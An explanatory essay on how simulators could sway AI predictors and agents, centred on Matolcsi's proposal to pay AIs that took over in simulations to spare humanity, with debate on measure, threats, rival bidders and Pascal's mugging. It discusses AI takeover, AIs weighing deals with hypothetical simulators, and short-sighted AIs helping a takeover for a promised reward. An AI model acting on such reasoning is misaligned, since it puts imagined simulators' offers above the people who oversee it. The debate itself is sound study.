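The oracle can't use the defence from stakes, because its task gives it no reason to treat one correct forecast as more important than another. If there are a million simulations for each unsimulated world, it reports what happens in the simulations. An agent that had the same beliefs but cared about the consequences would refuse to give up the territory.

This is a problem for proposals to make AI safer by building systems that only predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people might use such a system by giving it a condition and asking what it would then observe. A future hostile AI could run many simulations of the predictor and, by changing what happens in them, cause it to make "essentially arbitrary predictions". Adding more conditions doesn't easily help, because whatever the users specify could also happen in a simulation. Some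 conditions might even make the predictor assign a higher probability to being in a simulation. For example, if the users tell it to assume a lucky result from a true random number generator, it may treat the luck as evidence that someone arranged the result.

Users would like to tell the predictor to assume that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi makes this assumption without saying so when someone asks him for the probability of rain. But a system that has learned only to predict its own observations may have no way to apply the assumption, because no observation distinguishes a perfect simulation from reality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a solution would probably require something more like an agent, which people who build predictors are trying to avoid.

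A commenter on the oracle story suggested making the oracle care only about giving its makers accurate answers in the unsimulated world. In the earlier example, it would then forecast a 90% chance of approval after a war and 20% after giving in, however many simulations it expected. Such an oracle still reports probabilities, but it has to care where its answers are right. Matolcsi agreed with several critics that nobody knows how to train even the honest oracle in his story. He presents the story as a thought experiment with little bearing on near-term AI.

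The oracle's users could also keep the forecasts separate from the decision. They could ask for one forecast for each kind of world the oracle might be in, and then weight the forecasts by the stakes, though they would have to supply the weights themselves. If the simulations were favored a million to one and the stakes outside them were 10^20, the users would go to war.

### Where the weights come from

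Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that replacing probabilities with expected values doesn't remove the problem. To calculate an expected value, an agent must multiply the effect of its action in each world by a weight for that world, so it still needs a prior over worlds, which Ngo saw as the source of the problem. He preferred to say that an agent is in many places at once, with no fact about which one it is "really" in, and that how much it cares about each depends on a kind of bargaining among the parts of its mind.

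Matolcsi answered that there might be an objective measure of how real each world is. Even with such a measure, simulators could change an agent's probability of being in a simulation by running more copies of it. But he argued that expected values are "not hackable in the same way". If simulators put a copy of the agent in a tiny simulation, the agent doesn't care much about what happens there. If they put it in a large one, or promise it something outside the simulation, it has a real reason to take their wishes into account, which he regards as a fair deal.

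This reply works against simulators who rely only on the number of copies they run. In the example with stakes of 10^20, the agent can ignore a million copies without knowing its prior very precisely. But it would comply under a different prior that raised the weight of the simulators' universe, relative to its own, by a factor of more than 10^14, or about 47 bits. The programs for the Game of Life showed that the choice of universal machine can change the length of a description by hundreds of bits. The simulators don't have to change anyone's prior if they can find agents whose priors already favour them.

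Matolcsi asked whether Ngo thought people simply choose a prior, as they choose their ethics, and can later bargain with beings who chose differently. Ngo said this was a good summary of his view. He added that mathematics would make some priors much more natural than others, so the choice would be only partly arbitrary. He admitted that this didn't explain why it feels as though there is a fact about what one will experience next.

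*PSA*, a forum post from 2026, proposes that an agent do without a prior. The agent would instead add up everything it cares about across all possible worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, so that one more happy life would always increase the total. But the total for an infinite collection of worlds seems to depend on the order in which the agent adds them. The post suggests that the only principled order may be one that comes from a universal machine, in which case the agent would still have to choose a machine.

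## Simulators who offer payment or make threats

An agent in a brief simulation usually has little to gain there, so it loses little by acting as if it were in the unsimulated world. Simulators can change this by promising the agent a reward in their own universe. The reward may be large enough to outweigh what the agent gives up, but the simulators have to use their own resources to provide it.

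### Ten planets for one

In 2024, Matolcsi proposed the most detailed scheme of this kind. In it, a human civilization has built an AI that shares its values and has settled a large part of the universe. The civilization uses some of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build their first powerful AIs. In each simulation, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

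To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is simulated, it will get at most a server to run on.

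An AI in the unsimulated world can't tell that nobody will pay it, so it has the same reason to rewrite its code. It can then conquer everything except Earth. As it spreads, it becomes more confident that nobody is simulating it, but by then it has already made the commitment.

Suppose again that humanity keeps control of its AI in half of all branches of history and runs two simulations each time. The AI values all planets equally, wherever they are. If it counts copies, it has three equally likely situations to consider. Sparing the humans gains ten planets in two of them and loses one planet in the third, for an average gain of

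(10 + 10 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 planets.

If it weights by measure, it looks at where the planets are. Sparing the humans brings it 20 planets in the branches that humanity won and costs it one planet in the branches that humanity lost. Each group has half the measure, so the gain is

(½ × 20) − (½ × 1) = 9.5 planets.

The gains are 20 times the losses either way, so the AI should accept. The simulators could offer much less, since anything over half a planet per simulation would be enough. A larger payment could still be enough if the AI has doubts.

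Matolcsi would also adjust the payment to the AI's behaviour. He would reduce it for each person the AI killed while taking over, and give only two planets if the AI left just a small population alive and free. He would add as many as ten planets for improvements to Earth that the people living there didn't object to.

The scheme has no effect on an AI that refuses to take hypothetical simulators seriously, and Matolcsi considers this one of the more serious objections. The scheme also does little to prevent killing during the takeover. In a universe of 10^22 planets, raising the chance of victory by one in a million is worth 10^16 planets to the AI, so it would give up a ten-planet reward for that increase.

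### What the number of simulations adds

Soares first replied with a case in which humanity survives in only one branch in a billion but runs a trillion simulations there. If the AI counts copies, it is 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as outside one. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the outside world should ignore this figure and compare resources. Everything the survivors could give it would be worth only a billionth of a universe after weighting by measure, and the AI already has a whole universe available to it.

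Soares had missed that the humans were asking for only one planet, and he agreed that the deal was worthwhile when Greenblatt pointed this out. Ten planets for each of a trillion simulations is ten trillion planets. Dividing by a billion leaves 10,000 planets in exchange for one.

But he still thought the number of simulations didn't matter. Suppose the winners set aside 1,000 planets. They could give them all to the AI in one simulation, give ten planets each to 100 AIs, or give a thousandth of a planet each to a million. An AI that adds up planets by measure values all three plans equally, although it is much more likely to be in a simulation under the last one. If the winners had another way to predict what the AI would do, they might not need to simulate it at all.

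Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that reasons perfectly. He would still run many simulations because a young AI might not reason perfectly. If it just asks whether it is probably in a simulation and acts on the answer, a million small payments will influence it more than one big one. He expects the extra simulations to use few resources compared with the planets.

Soares also doubted that the winners could guess what an AI in another branch wanted, since it might value paperclips, gold obelisks or almost anything else. If specifying its goals takes 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible sets of goals, too many for one civilization to pay an AI for each. Matolcsi answered that each winning civilization could pick one set at random, with the same odds as in real takeovers. An AI with a given set of goals might take over in only 2^-100 of the losing branches, but it would also get paid in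 2^-100 of the winning ones. The two fractions cancel, so the deal is as good for that AI as for any other.

### The price of a star

The size of the payment depends mainly on the measure of the winning branches. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, an event with two equally likely outcomes splits history into two branches of equal measure. If humanity needed 75 such events to turn out favorably, the winning branches would have 2^-75 of the measure, or about one part in 4 × 10^22, which is roughly one divided by the number of stars in the visible universe. Even if the winners spent everything they owned, they could buy the losers only about one star after weighting by measure.

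Soares chose 75 because it marks this threshold, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He guessed that people about to be killed by an AI would have far less than 2^-75 of their measure in branches where they survive.

This can be true even if a well-informed person gives humanity a 20% chance of controlling AI. Someone who has never calculated the thousandth digit of pi may give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but the digit is the same in every branch. The difficulty of controlling AI could be similar. People may be unsure whether they will succeed even if nearly all the branches from their present situation end the same way.

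The winners could come from branches that split off earlier, since more of those branches would have time to do better. But Soares pointed out that the winners would then have more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to favour ours. People in branches that split off a minute before the disaster would remember us and care most about us, but almost none of them would survive.

Matolcsi thought the winners don't have to be the same people, only similar enough that his making the proposal is evidence that they would carry it out. He was therefore happy to go back 200 years. He also thought going back even a few decades would leave plenty of winning branches.

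Greenblatt supported this with a calculation about Soares. Suppose Soares's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion, and that a single quantum event about 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him was born. That event then changes the measure of the winning branches by about 10^-10, which is nearly four trillion times 2^-75. A few lucky events in the past ten years might also have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work. At the same rate, that week would change the measure by about one in ten trillion, which is still billions of times 2^-75.

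Matolcsi concluded that if chance events mattered so little, Soares would do more good by fighting malaria. Soares replied that he worked for the sake of worlds where the outcome was still open. He agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, but guessed that a doomed Earth would need more if they started today. Since nothing in the scheme requires the worlds to split that late, the winners can probably compensate the AI for a star, though perhaps not for what it actually loses by sparing humanity.

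### What a year's delay costs

An AI that can turn the whole Earth into factories might launch its first spacecraft sooner than one that has to keep the planet habitable. The later it launches, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the universe is expanding. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Three galaxies may contain hundreds of billions of stars, so ten planets would be far too few to make up for the loss.

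The AI could lose more from a delay if aliens are also expanding. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would be here by now. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of its resources in total.

The table shows the least that the winners would have to pay if their universe is as large as the AI's.

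| Share of the measure in winning branches | Sparing humanity costs the AI one star | Sparing humanity costs the AI a hundred-millionth of its universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 star | A hundred-millionth of the winners' universe |
| 1/1,000 | About 1,000 stars | About 1/100,000 of their universe |
| One in a billion | About a billion stars | Ten times everything they own |
| 2^-75 | About 4 × 10^22 stars | About 400 trillion times everything they own |

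If winning branches have a billionth of the measure, the winners can easily compensate the AI for a star but not for a year's delay. Greenblatt's argument about Soares shows only that these branches' share is at least about one in ten billion, so it isn't enough to save the scheme if the AI is in a hurry.

Greenblatt had other reasons to expect a larger share. He guessed that evolved life, including aliens, controls about half of all resources and cares a lot about not being wiped out. He thought a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep an AI from killing everyone. On a more cautious estimate, evolved life has 1% of the measure and spends a millionth of its resources on rescuing strangers, which also comes to a hundred-millionth. He later suggested a total payment of around a ten-millionth, and more to change how the AI takes over.

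Matolcsi thinks people would be willing to give up this much. If the winners divided the universe equally among eight billion people, 80 of them could provide a hundred-millionth of it by giving up their shares. He also doubts the delay would matter much, because the AI might spend a long time thinking before it launched probes that it couldn't call back. It could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. One critic disagreed, arguing that without Earth as a base, the AI would lose a significant fraction of the future and rival AIs would have time to appear.

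### Insurance between strangers

Greenblatt's figures include payments by aliens, who might have their own reasons to join in. In one of his examples, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI. Each planet agrees that if it keeps control, it will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. The agreement reduces each population's chance of dying from 1/2 to 1/8, because they now die only if all three planets lose control.

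Soares objected that competent civilizations would work out they didn't need the insurance. By analogy, nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge tumour. Greenblatt replied that everyone might have wanted to join at age ten, before anyone had started smoking. Under updateless decision theory, the winners should honour the agreement because they would have wanted it before they knew the result.

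Soares did not object to honouring such agreements, but he was suspicious of an offer that was good only for people who didn't think too hard about it. He also expected failures to be correlated. If all three planets face the same problem, and it is either easy for everyone or too hard for everyone, they will all succeed or all fail, and the insurance will leave their chance of dying at 50%.

### Capture or fair trade

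An AI that spares humanity in return for ten planets is doing what hypothetical simulators want because it gives weight to being in their simulation. This fits the definition of capture. But the AI also gets more of what it wants, by its own measure, and Matolcsi says there is no trick. People in lucky branches are giving up planets to save people in unlucky ones.

Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. The AI would trade one planet for ten others, and Matolcsi would give up ten distant planets to save his friends and their children on this one. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, would lose from the exchange, since ten planets can hold more people than one. Matolcsi accepts this and expects that people with his more ordinary concerns could supply the resources for the scheme themselves.

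A critic pointed out that the winners could instead make more Earths in their own universe, which would take fewer planets than giving an AI ten for each one it spared. So the winners gain only if they care about the original inhabitants of the unsimulated Earth in a way that new copies would not satisfy.

The AI gains only if the simulators keep their promise. People today cannot bind their descendants, and one commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought that a child who vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way would usually keep the vow. If the AI expects only half of the winners to pay, the 20 planets in the first example count as ten, which is still ten times what it gives up.

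Even then, the copy that gives up Earth in the unsimulated world receives nothing, because the planets go to copies in other branches. This is a good trade for an AI that cares about all branches. An AI that cares only about its own branch has no reason to keep its side of the deal once it learns it isn't in a simulation, so the scheme requires it to rewrite its code before it can find out.

This requirement makes the scheme look less like a trade between equals. Matolcsi even considers altering the thoughts of simulated AIs so that they underestimate humanity's chance of success, though he isn't sure this would be ethical. An unsimulated AI that reached a low estimate then couldn't trust it. An AI that accepts the deal because it can no longer rely on its own reasoning has arguably been captured, even if the planets it is offered are real.

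The weighting itself can also distort the terms of a trade. Suppose the laws of the simulators' universe take 50 fewer bits to describe than the laws of the AI's universe, and planets are otherwise equally easy to locate in both. One planet in the simulators' universe then counts for as much as about a quadrillion planets in the AI's own. The AI would give up a thousand galaxies of a hundred billion planets each for a single planet there and still judge that it had received more than it gave. Whether the trade is fair depends on whether the AI would keep this weighting after considering how much the weighting leads it to give away.

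Soares came to think that simulators don't need to hide the simulation, at least when they find a real AI in their own part of the universe. They could let the AI give its makers one star and then reward it with two, or they could introduce themselves, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers another. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers get one. The AI is in effect making a sale to its neighbours. But its makers aren't party to the sale, and Soares warned that buyers might want the makers for reasons they wouldn't like.

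### Agents that want less than a universe

An AI that values every planet equally won't give up a universe for anything less than a universe. But some AIs might want only to survive, to protect their reward signal, or to complete one difficult but limited task. Matolcsi would ask these AIs for much more. They would have to create a successor that shared human values and hand over power to it, with their own protection guaranteed.

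If a simulated AI does this, the simulators guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it only spares the humans, the simulators flip a coin to decide whether to shut it down. If it harms the humans, it has at most a 25% chance of survival.

Suppose that handing over power, rather than only sparing the humans, would lower the AI's chance of survival from 100% to 99% in the unsimulated world but raise it from 50% to 100% in a simulation. The AI should then hand over power if its weight for being in a simulation is more than 1/51, or about 2%. The simulators have to keep one program running, and in return people like them may get an entire universe. Matolcsi came to doubt that this would work, partly because other simulators could make the same AI competing offers.

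AI developers may unintentionally produce systems with such limited goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs that have learned to want whatever made training favour them. One might want a high reward for its current task, another only a good result from its current action, and a third for its developers to keep using it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that satisfying many of them would take modest or trivial resources.

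Simulators can reward such an AI inside the simulation, where giving it a high score takes almost no resources. The AI can't gain more outside, because a perfect score is worth the same to it everywhere. But the reward now goes to the simulated copy, so a long description does protect the agent. If the gap is 40 bits, as before, and simulators offer as much as the agent would lose outside, they need about 1.1 trillion copies to sway it. For an AI that cares about a single action, each copy might need to run for only a moment.

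Some AIs might lack even this protection. Redwood Research suggests that training could favour an AI that always acts as if it were in training, because it would never slack off by mistake. Such an AI behaves as if someone were certain to be scoring it, even if it gives that possibility only a 1% weight. Simulators who score its actions would therefore have to outweigh only the other people who might be scoring it, and not the unsimulated worlds where nobody is.

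Hostile simulators could take advantage of this too. Redwood Research mentions that a short-sighted AI might help with a takeover because it believes that a future AI, already in power, is simulating it and will reward it for helping.

An AI that appears to have a limited goal can also be hiding a larger one. OpenAI notes that an AI may seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other objective. An AI whose other objective is to fill the universe with paperclips won't give up the universe in exchange for a high score. An AI that does want only reward may still not believe the offer. Developers can test for reward-seeking by honestly offering an AI control over its own reward in an isolated environment, but Redwood Research thinks the AI may well suspect a trick.

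### Threats

Simulators could also threaten to do something terrible if the agent refuses. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare would be an easy target, because suffering may take very little computing to produce. By the earlier figures, eight billion brains use about a millionth of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. If simulated minds are as efficient, simulators could use that much energy to make as many people suffer as now live on Earth.

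Simulators could make up for long descriptions by running more victims. With the same 40-bit gap, they would need about 1.1 trillion times as many victims to match the weight of the people on the unsimulated Earth. Running them would take only about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output.

Happy minds needn't take more energy than suffering ones, so the simulators could offer to create happy people instead of threatening to create suffering ones. But they have to deliver a reward whenever the agent complies. They have to carry out a threat only when it refuses, so if it always complies, threats use almost no resources.

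This gives the agent a reason to refuse every time. Suppose the simulators gain 100 if the agent complies and lose 1 if it refuses and they carry out the threat. On average, they gain from making threats if the agent gives in more than once in 101 threats. An agent that reliably refuses makes the threats pointless. Soares relies on this reasoning when he says that "sane reasoners ignore that sort of threat". Matolcsi thinks Soares may be right, but opposes threats mainly for moral reasons. He thinks it is wrong to try to make the world as bad as possible by another agent's values, whether or not that agent can feel anything.

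Refusing works only against simulators who can predict that the agent will refuse and who stop making threats that gain them nothing. Others may have bound themselves to carry out their threats, or may enjoy doing so. Suppose 1,000 groups of simulators would threaten an agent that gives in, and it would lose 10 units of value to each, or 10,000 in total. If it refuses and five groups carry out their threats, each causing 100 units of harm, it loses only 500 units. If 200 groups carry them out, it loses 20,000, and giving in would have been better. Nobody has a good way to estimate these numbers. One commenter warned that deals of this kind could be dangerous and advised against strong commitments to them. Matolcsi agreed that people shouldn't make firm promises until someone has worked out how to deal with blackmail.

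The agent also has to tell threats from offers. Matolcsi wants every AI in his simulations to be better off than if nobody had created it, so that his terms don't count as a threat. Soares thought the terms would still be a threat to an AI that cares about what its copies experience, weighted by how many there are.

The disagreement may depend on whether the AI averages survival across its copies or adds it up. Suppose an AI wants only to survive, and would be certain to survive after taking over the unsimulated world. Simulators then run two more copies, each with the same measure as the unsimulated one, and give each a 25% chance of survival because it harmed the humans. The average chance across all three copies is 50%, so an AI that treats measure as probability is worse off than it would be without the simulations. But the expected number of surviving copies rises from 1 to 1.5, so an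 AI that adds up survival across its copies is better off.

### A limit on promises and threats

In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create 3^^^3 happy people. That number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that counts every life equally might pay anyway, because the number is large enough to outweigh any ordinary doubt. In Yudkowsky's original version, the stranger threatens to kill people instead, and names an even larger number.

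Matolcsi answers that such a large reward is impossible if the total measure is finite. He could spend the five dollars on an ice cream, and he thinks the moments in which he and others like him face this kind of choice have a share of the total measure that isn't entirely negligible. So nothing in the rest of the multiverse can be 3^^^3 times as valuable as the ice cream.

For example, suppose those moments have 10^-30 of the total measure, and the ice cream makes them better by a hundredth of the difference between the worst possible moment and the best. The ice cream then has a weighted value of 10^-32. Changing every moment in the multiverse from the worst to the best would have a value of 1, so no promise or threat can be worth more than 10^32 ice creams, whatever number the stranger names.

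The agent should still accept some very large promises. For example, it should pay if it thinks there is one chance in a million that the stranger can deliver 10^20 ice creams' worth of value. Matolcsi thinks the weighting also gives sensible answers for less extreme numbers, but he doesn't go into the details.

The same limit applies to simulators. If their laws take 250 bits, all the planets they could give away and all the people they could torture have a combined measure of at most 2^-250. Suppose the agent's own laws take 200 bits and complying would ruin a trillionth of its universe's measure, or about 2^-240. If ruining a moment destroys as much value as the simulators could add to or take from one, the agent can refuse however many planets or victims they name. Simulators whose laws take 150 bits could affect up to 2^90 times as much measure as the agent stands to lose, so the limit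 doesn't protect the agent from them.

The agent also needs a limit on how good or bad a single moment can be. Without one, a stranger could promise one moment of happiness 3^^^3 times as good as an ice cream, and the finite total measure would not rule it out.

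## Rival simulators who want different things

In the schemes described so far, only one group of simulators tries to influence the agent. But anyone with enough computing power can simulate an agent, including people who want it to do the opposite of what the first group wants. A powerful AI could even simulate its own past.

### An AI that simulates its own youth

Under Matolcsi's proposal, if humanity keeps control of AI, it would simulate AI takeovers and reward the AIs that spare people. An AI that has just taken over should think it is probably in one of humanity's simulations. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI that really has won can later simulate its own early life, so a young AI has to consider that it may be in one of those simulations rather than one of humanity's.

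Suppose humanity wins in a fraction p of branches and runs s simulations in each. The AI wins in the other branches and runs m simulations of itself in each. The young AI's possible situations then have these weights:

- humanity's simulations: p × s
- the AI's own simulations: (1 − p) × m
- the unsimulated takeover: 1 − p

The probability p′ that the young AI gives to being in one of humanity's simulations is

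p′ = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(m + 1)].

Solving for the AI's simulations gives

m + 1 = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − p′)/p′.

When p and p′ are both small, this is close to Bushnaq's formula, s × p/p′.

For example, suppose p is 1% and humanity runs a million simulations. If the AI runs none, its younger self should be 99.99% sure that humanity is simulating it. To bring this down to 0.1%, the AI needs to run about 10 million simulations itself.

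Bushnaq says that the AI has a large spending advantage, but here it needs ten times as many simulations as humanity. The AI has the advantage only when p′ is larger than p. The last column of the table shows how large a reward each of humanity's simulations would have to give the AI if the AI loses an amount c by sparing humans everywhere else, including in its own simulations.

| Probability left for humanity's simulations (p′) | Simulations the AI runs | Payment needed per human simulation |
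|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 10,000 | More than c |
| 10% | About 91,000 | More than 9c |
| 1% | 1 million | More than 99c |
| 0.1% | About 10 million | More than 999c |

Running millions of copies would probably take fewer resources than leaving ten planets to humans, though another commenter thought it would take more. Even if each simulation included eight billion people using 20 watts each, running ten million simulations at once would use about four billionths of the Sun's output. Bushnaq expects the AI to need much less, because short and crude simulations might be enough to fool a young AI.

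### Why humanity has to pay about c/p

Bushnaq concludes that humanity must spend on the order of c/p to make the AI spare people. The reason is easiest to see by leaving out the simulations. Humanity pays a total of T in the branches it wins, and the AI gives up c in the branches it wins. An AI that weights both by measure accepts when

p × T > (1 − p) × c, or T > c(1 − p)/p.

For small p, this is about c/p. If the AI loses one planet by sparing humans and p is 1%, humanity has to give the AI more than 99 planets in total, however many simulations humanity runs.

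Humanity might try to offer fewer planets by running many simulations. Suppose it runs a million but sets aside only ten planets for all of them. A young AI that considers only whether it is probably simulated would comply, and would give up 0.99 planets to get 0.1, both weighted by measure. The grown AI has a reason to prevent this mistake by running simulations of its own, provided its younger self can predict that it will.

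If humanity sets aside 1,000 planets, the AI gets 10 planets by the same measure for the 0.99 it gives up. The grown AI then wants its younger self to accept, so it has no reason to interfere. The possibility of counter-simulations therefore stops humanity from offering less than about c/p, but it shouldn't force humanity to offer more.

Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen. Like Soares, he thought an AI that reasons well would ignore the number of simulations and consider only its chance of winning and the size of the payment. He compared it to Alice and Bob fighting over a chocolate pie. If Bob has a 1% chance of winning, he can expect to negotiate for about 1% of the pie, and simulating Alice wouldn't get him more.

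He worried that humanity's share might secure only one more year of human life instead of a billion. Greenblatt thought a very small share would be enough. By his earlier estimate, a hundred-millionth of the universe's resources could keep an AI from killing everyone. With a 1% chance of winning, humanity has a million times that much to bargain with.

### Bidding for Earth

Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that running the simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the agent. To cancel humanity's offer, a rival has to offer the agent more, and he thinks few rivals would want to.

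The grown AI is an especially weak bidder. If it wants to fill planets with paperclips, it can't reward its younger self with one of those planets, because it would have made the paperclips anyway. Its simulations may change what the young AI believes, but a young AI that wants only paperclips has nothing to gain or lose in them. By the yielding condition, such an AI should ignore them and compare humanity's reward with what it would lose in the unsimulated world.

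An AI with different goals does have something to offer. One commenter asked why a paperclip-making AI wouldn't copy humanity's scheme and reward other AIs for rewriting themselves to want paperclips. Suppose it makes this offer to an AI that wants staples, and their universes have equal measure. The paperclip AI will give at most one planet of staples for one planet of paperclips, and the staple AI won't accept less. Neither can gain from the exchange, and any resources spent arranging it make both worse off.

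Matolcsi would give up a whole galaxy in worlds where humanity wins to keep Earth in worlds where humanity loses. He thinks other AIs could also care about particular planets, but that few would, because they have nothing in our universe that they already want to protect.

AIs that value all planets equally could still trade if one object served both their goals. Matolcsi's example is an object that is both a paperclip and a corkscrew. Suppose a planet can produce 100 paperclips, 100 corkscrews or 80 combined objects. If two AIs have one planet each, each AI gets 100 of the objects it wants by working alone and 160 by cooperating. By leaving Earth out of the deal, the AI that wants paperclips would therefore give up 1.6 planets' worth of paperclips instead of one, which is still far less than the ten that humanity offers.

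Soares expected more serious competition, mostly from parties that don't run simulations. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips in return for one planet of staples. If that branch has ten times the measure of humanity's winning branches, its two planets count for as much as 20 of humanity's, so an offer of ten planets from humanity would lose.

Still, this is an odd offer for the other AI to make. If it valued staples in proportion to measure, it would gain from trading two planets for one only if that one had more measure than the two combined, and then the paperclip AI would lose by accepting. So the other AI must care unusually strongly about having some staples in that universe, much as people care about Earth.

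An AI with a whole universe can also accept both offers, sparing Earth and making staples on Mars. The offers conflict only if they concern the same planet, or if the AI receives so many that it runs out of planets. A simulator who wants Earth spared therefore has to match only the most that any rival would offer for Earth, or for an ordinary planet if the AI has none to spare.

Greenblatt made a similar point about the people themselves. Some aliens might pay to have humans left in peace, and others might pay much more to use them in strange rituals. If the AI has stored scans of human minds, it can sell copies to both groups, though the people may not want their copies used that way.

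Simulators with more measure don't always want to bid. In another commenter's example, ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing a powerful AI that shared their values, while humans have a 0.01% chance. Those relatives' descendants would then have 2,000 times humanity's measure, and an AI might try to find out what they want before it considers any human offer.

A similar argument implies that people should be kind to crows, in case a civilization descended from crows is watching. Matolcsi doubted that such a civilization would care much about its less intelligent relatives. Humanity's descendants, by contrast, may include people who remember fearing that an AI would kill their families. If humanity's descendants spent a million times as large a share of their resources on Earth's fate as the crocodiles' descendants did, humanity would outbid them 500 to 1.

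Humanity's descendants may also have better uses for their planets. Soares imagined a competent civilization in which a few rogues might have launched a dangerous AI too early. The civilization could work out what that AI would have wanted and offer to trade with it directly. He expected deals like this to use up the resources set aside for insurance before anyone considered offering any to a stranger's AI.

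### Bidding for an AI that wants little

Competition matters more when an AI would give up a universe for very little. Matolcsi had hoped an AI that wanted only to survive would hand power to humans if simulators guaranteed its survival. But he noticed that the AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy live forever.

In the earlier example, handing over power raised the AI's chance of survival from 50% to 100% in a human simulation and lowered it from 100% to 99% in the unsimulated world. If the two worlds have equal measure, handing over power gives the AI an average survival chance of 99.5%.

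Suppose instead that the AI keeps power, spares the humans, and runs k copies of its younger self for each unsimulated one, all with the same measure and all certain to survive. The average is now

(0.5 + 1 + k) ÷ (2 + k),

which is above 99.5% when k is more than 98. An AI that adds up survivors instead of averaging needs only one such copy, because it then expects 2.5 survivors instead of 1.99.

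Matolcsi didn't know which plan the AI would prefer, but he expected it to spare the humans either way. Harming them would lower its chance in the human simulations from 50% to 25%, and it would give up very little by leaving them alone.

Other simulators can also make offers for the AI's universe, and Greenblatt expects them to keep raising those offers until they would be giving up about as much as the universe is worth. The first group might offer to keep one copy of the AI running, and the next might offer a thousand copies. Humanity then wouldn't get a universe in exchange for just running a server, though it could still trade with whoever did get the universe.

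Matolcsi saw some chance that humanity would be the first simulator the AI thought of. A young AI might agree to humanity's terms before it had worked out who else could make an offer. Since those terms require it to rewrite its own code, better offers might come too late. This depends on the AI being clever enough to take simulators seriously before it is able to compare them.

### Whether opposing wishes cancel out

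If enough simulators want different things, the agent may have no reason to do what any of them want. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his proposal could fail. An AI with no idea who is simulating it might do what it had already planned, or it might follow the most likely simulators, who could be hostile to humans. But he expects few other simulators to be as likely as a successful humanity, which has an obvious interest in simulating its own past.

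A commenter on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* raised the same objection about the oracle that advises humanity to surrender territory to aliens. Without evidence, simulators are no more likely to favour one side than the other. Future humans who won the war might simulate the oracle to counteract the aliens' simulations. Philosophers make a similar objection to Pascal's Wager, that one god might punish people for the same belief that another rewards.

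For an oracle that only makes predictions, the two sides have to cancel almost exactly for the real crisis to decide the recommendation. In the earlier example, war had a 70-point lead in approval in the unsimulated world, and giving in had a 90-point lead in the simulations. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real crisis, and half of them give war the 90-point lead instead. The simulations cancel out, so the oracle recommends war because of the one real crisis. If just one simulation switched from favoring war to favoring giving in, giving in would gain 180 points, more than war's 70-point lead, and the oracle would recommend giving in.

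An agent that weights by the stakes can tolerate a much less even split. If 50.1% of the million simulations reward giving in and 49.9% reward war by the same amount, only 2,000 are left after the rest cancel. The opposition cuts the simulators' lead by a factor of 500, or about nine bits. The agent then gives in only if its loss outside the simulations would be less than 2,000 times its gain in each one.

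The agent can still be vulnerable even if it doesn't know the exact split. If its best estimate is that 51% of the simulations reward giving in, it should act as if 20,000 were left, however unsure it is of that estimate. The simulators' incentives cancel completely only if the agent has no reason to lean either way.

Matolcsi thinks a superintelligent AI would find some reason. It might run its own simulations to learn which values are common among civilizations, and even a little information would be enough. One critic replied that no amount of computing would help much, because being in a simulation is very weak evidence about who runs it.

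The critic seems right that if a thousand kinds of civilization are equally likely to simulate the agent, learning that it is in a simulation doesn't change their relative odds. But those odds may have been uneven to begin with, since evolution may produce some values more often than others. The simulators' choice of what to simulate is also evidence about who they are, since an AI takeover on Earth would probably interest Earth's descendants more than it would interest most other civilizations.

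The critic also doubted that a probability distribution over all possible simulators is well defined. An agent that uses UDASSA has such a distribution, although it can't compute it exactly.

### An interest that simulators might share

Matolcsi also repeats his earlier point that all simulators would gain if humanity gave power to an AI built to work out and serve the simulators' values. An agent can infer that they would reward this even if it knows nothing else about them.

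Suppose 1,000 groups with different goals have equal measure and are equally likely to be simulating the agent. If the agent gives its universe to one group, it pleases only that group. If it gives the universe to an AI that divides it equally among all 1,000, each group gets a thousandth. In a universe of 10^22 planets, that is 10^19 planets per group, far more than a group would need to run a few simulations.

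However, if one of the 1,000 groups shares humanity's values, it is better off if humanity keeps the whole universe. That group would lose 99.9% of the universe if power were handed over, while the other 999 would gain 0.1% each, or 99.9% in total. If each group ran simulations in proportion to what it had at stake, the two sides would run equally many and cancel out.

The 999 groups also have more trouble coordinating. Each gets only a small part of the benefit from its own simulations, and may get its share even if it leaves the work to others. The single group that shares human values gets the full benefit from its own simulations. So even though nearly all simulators share Matolcsi's common interest, most simulations may not promote it.

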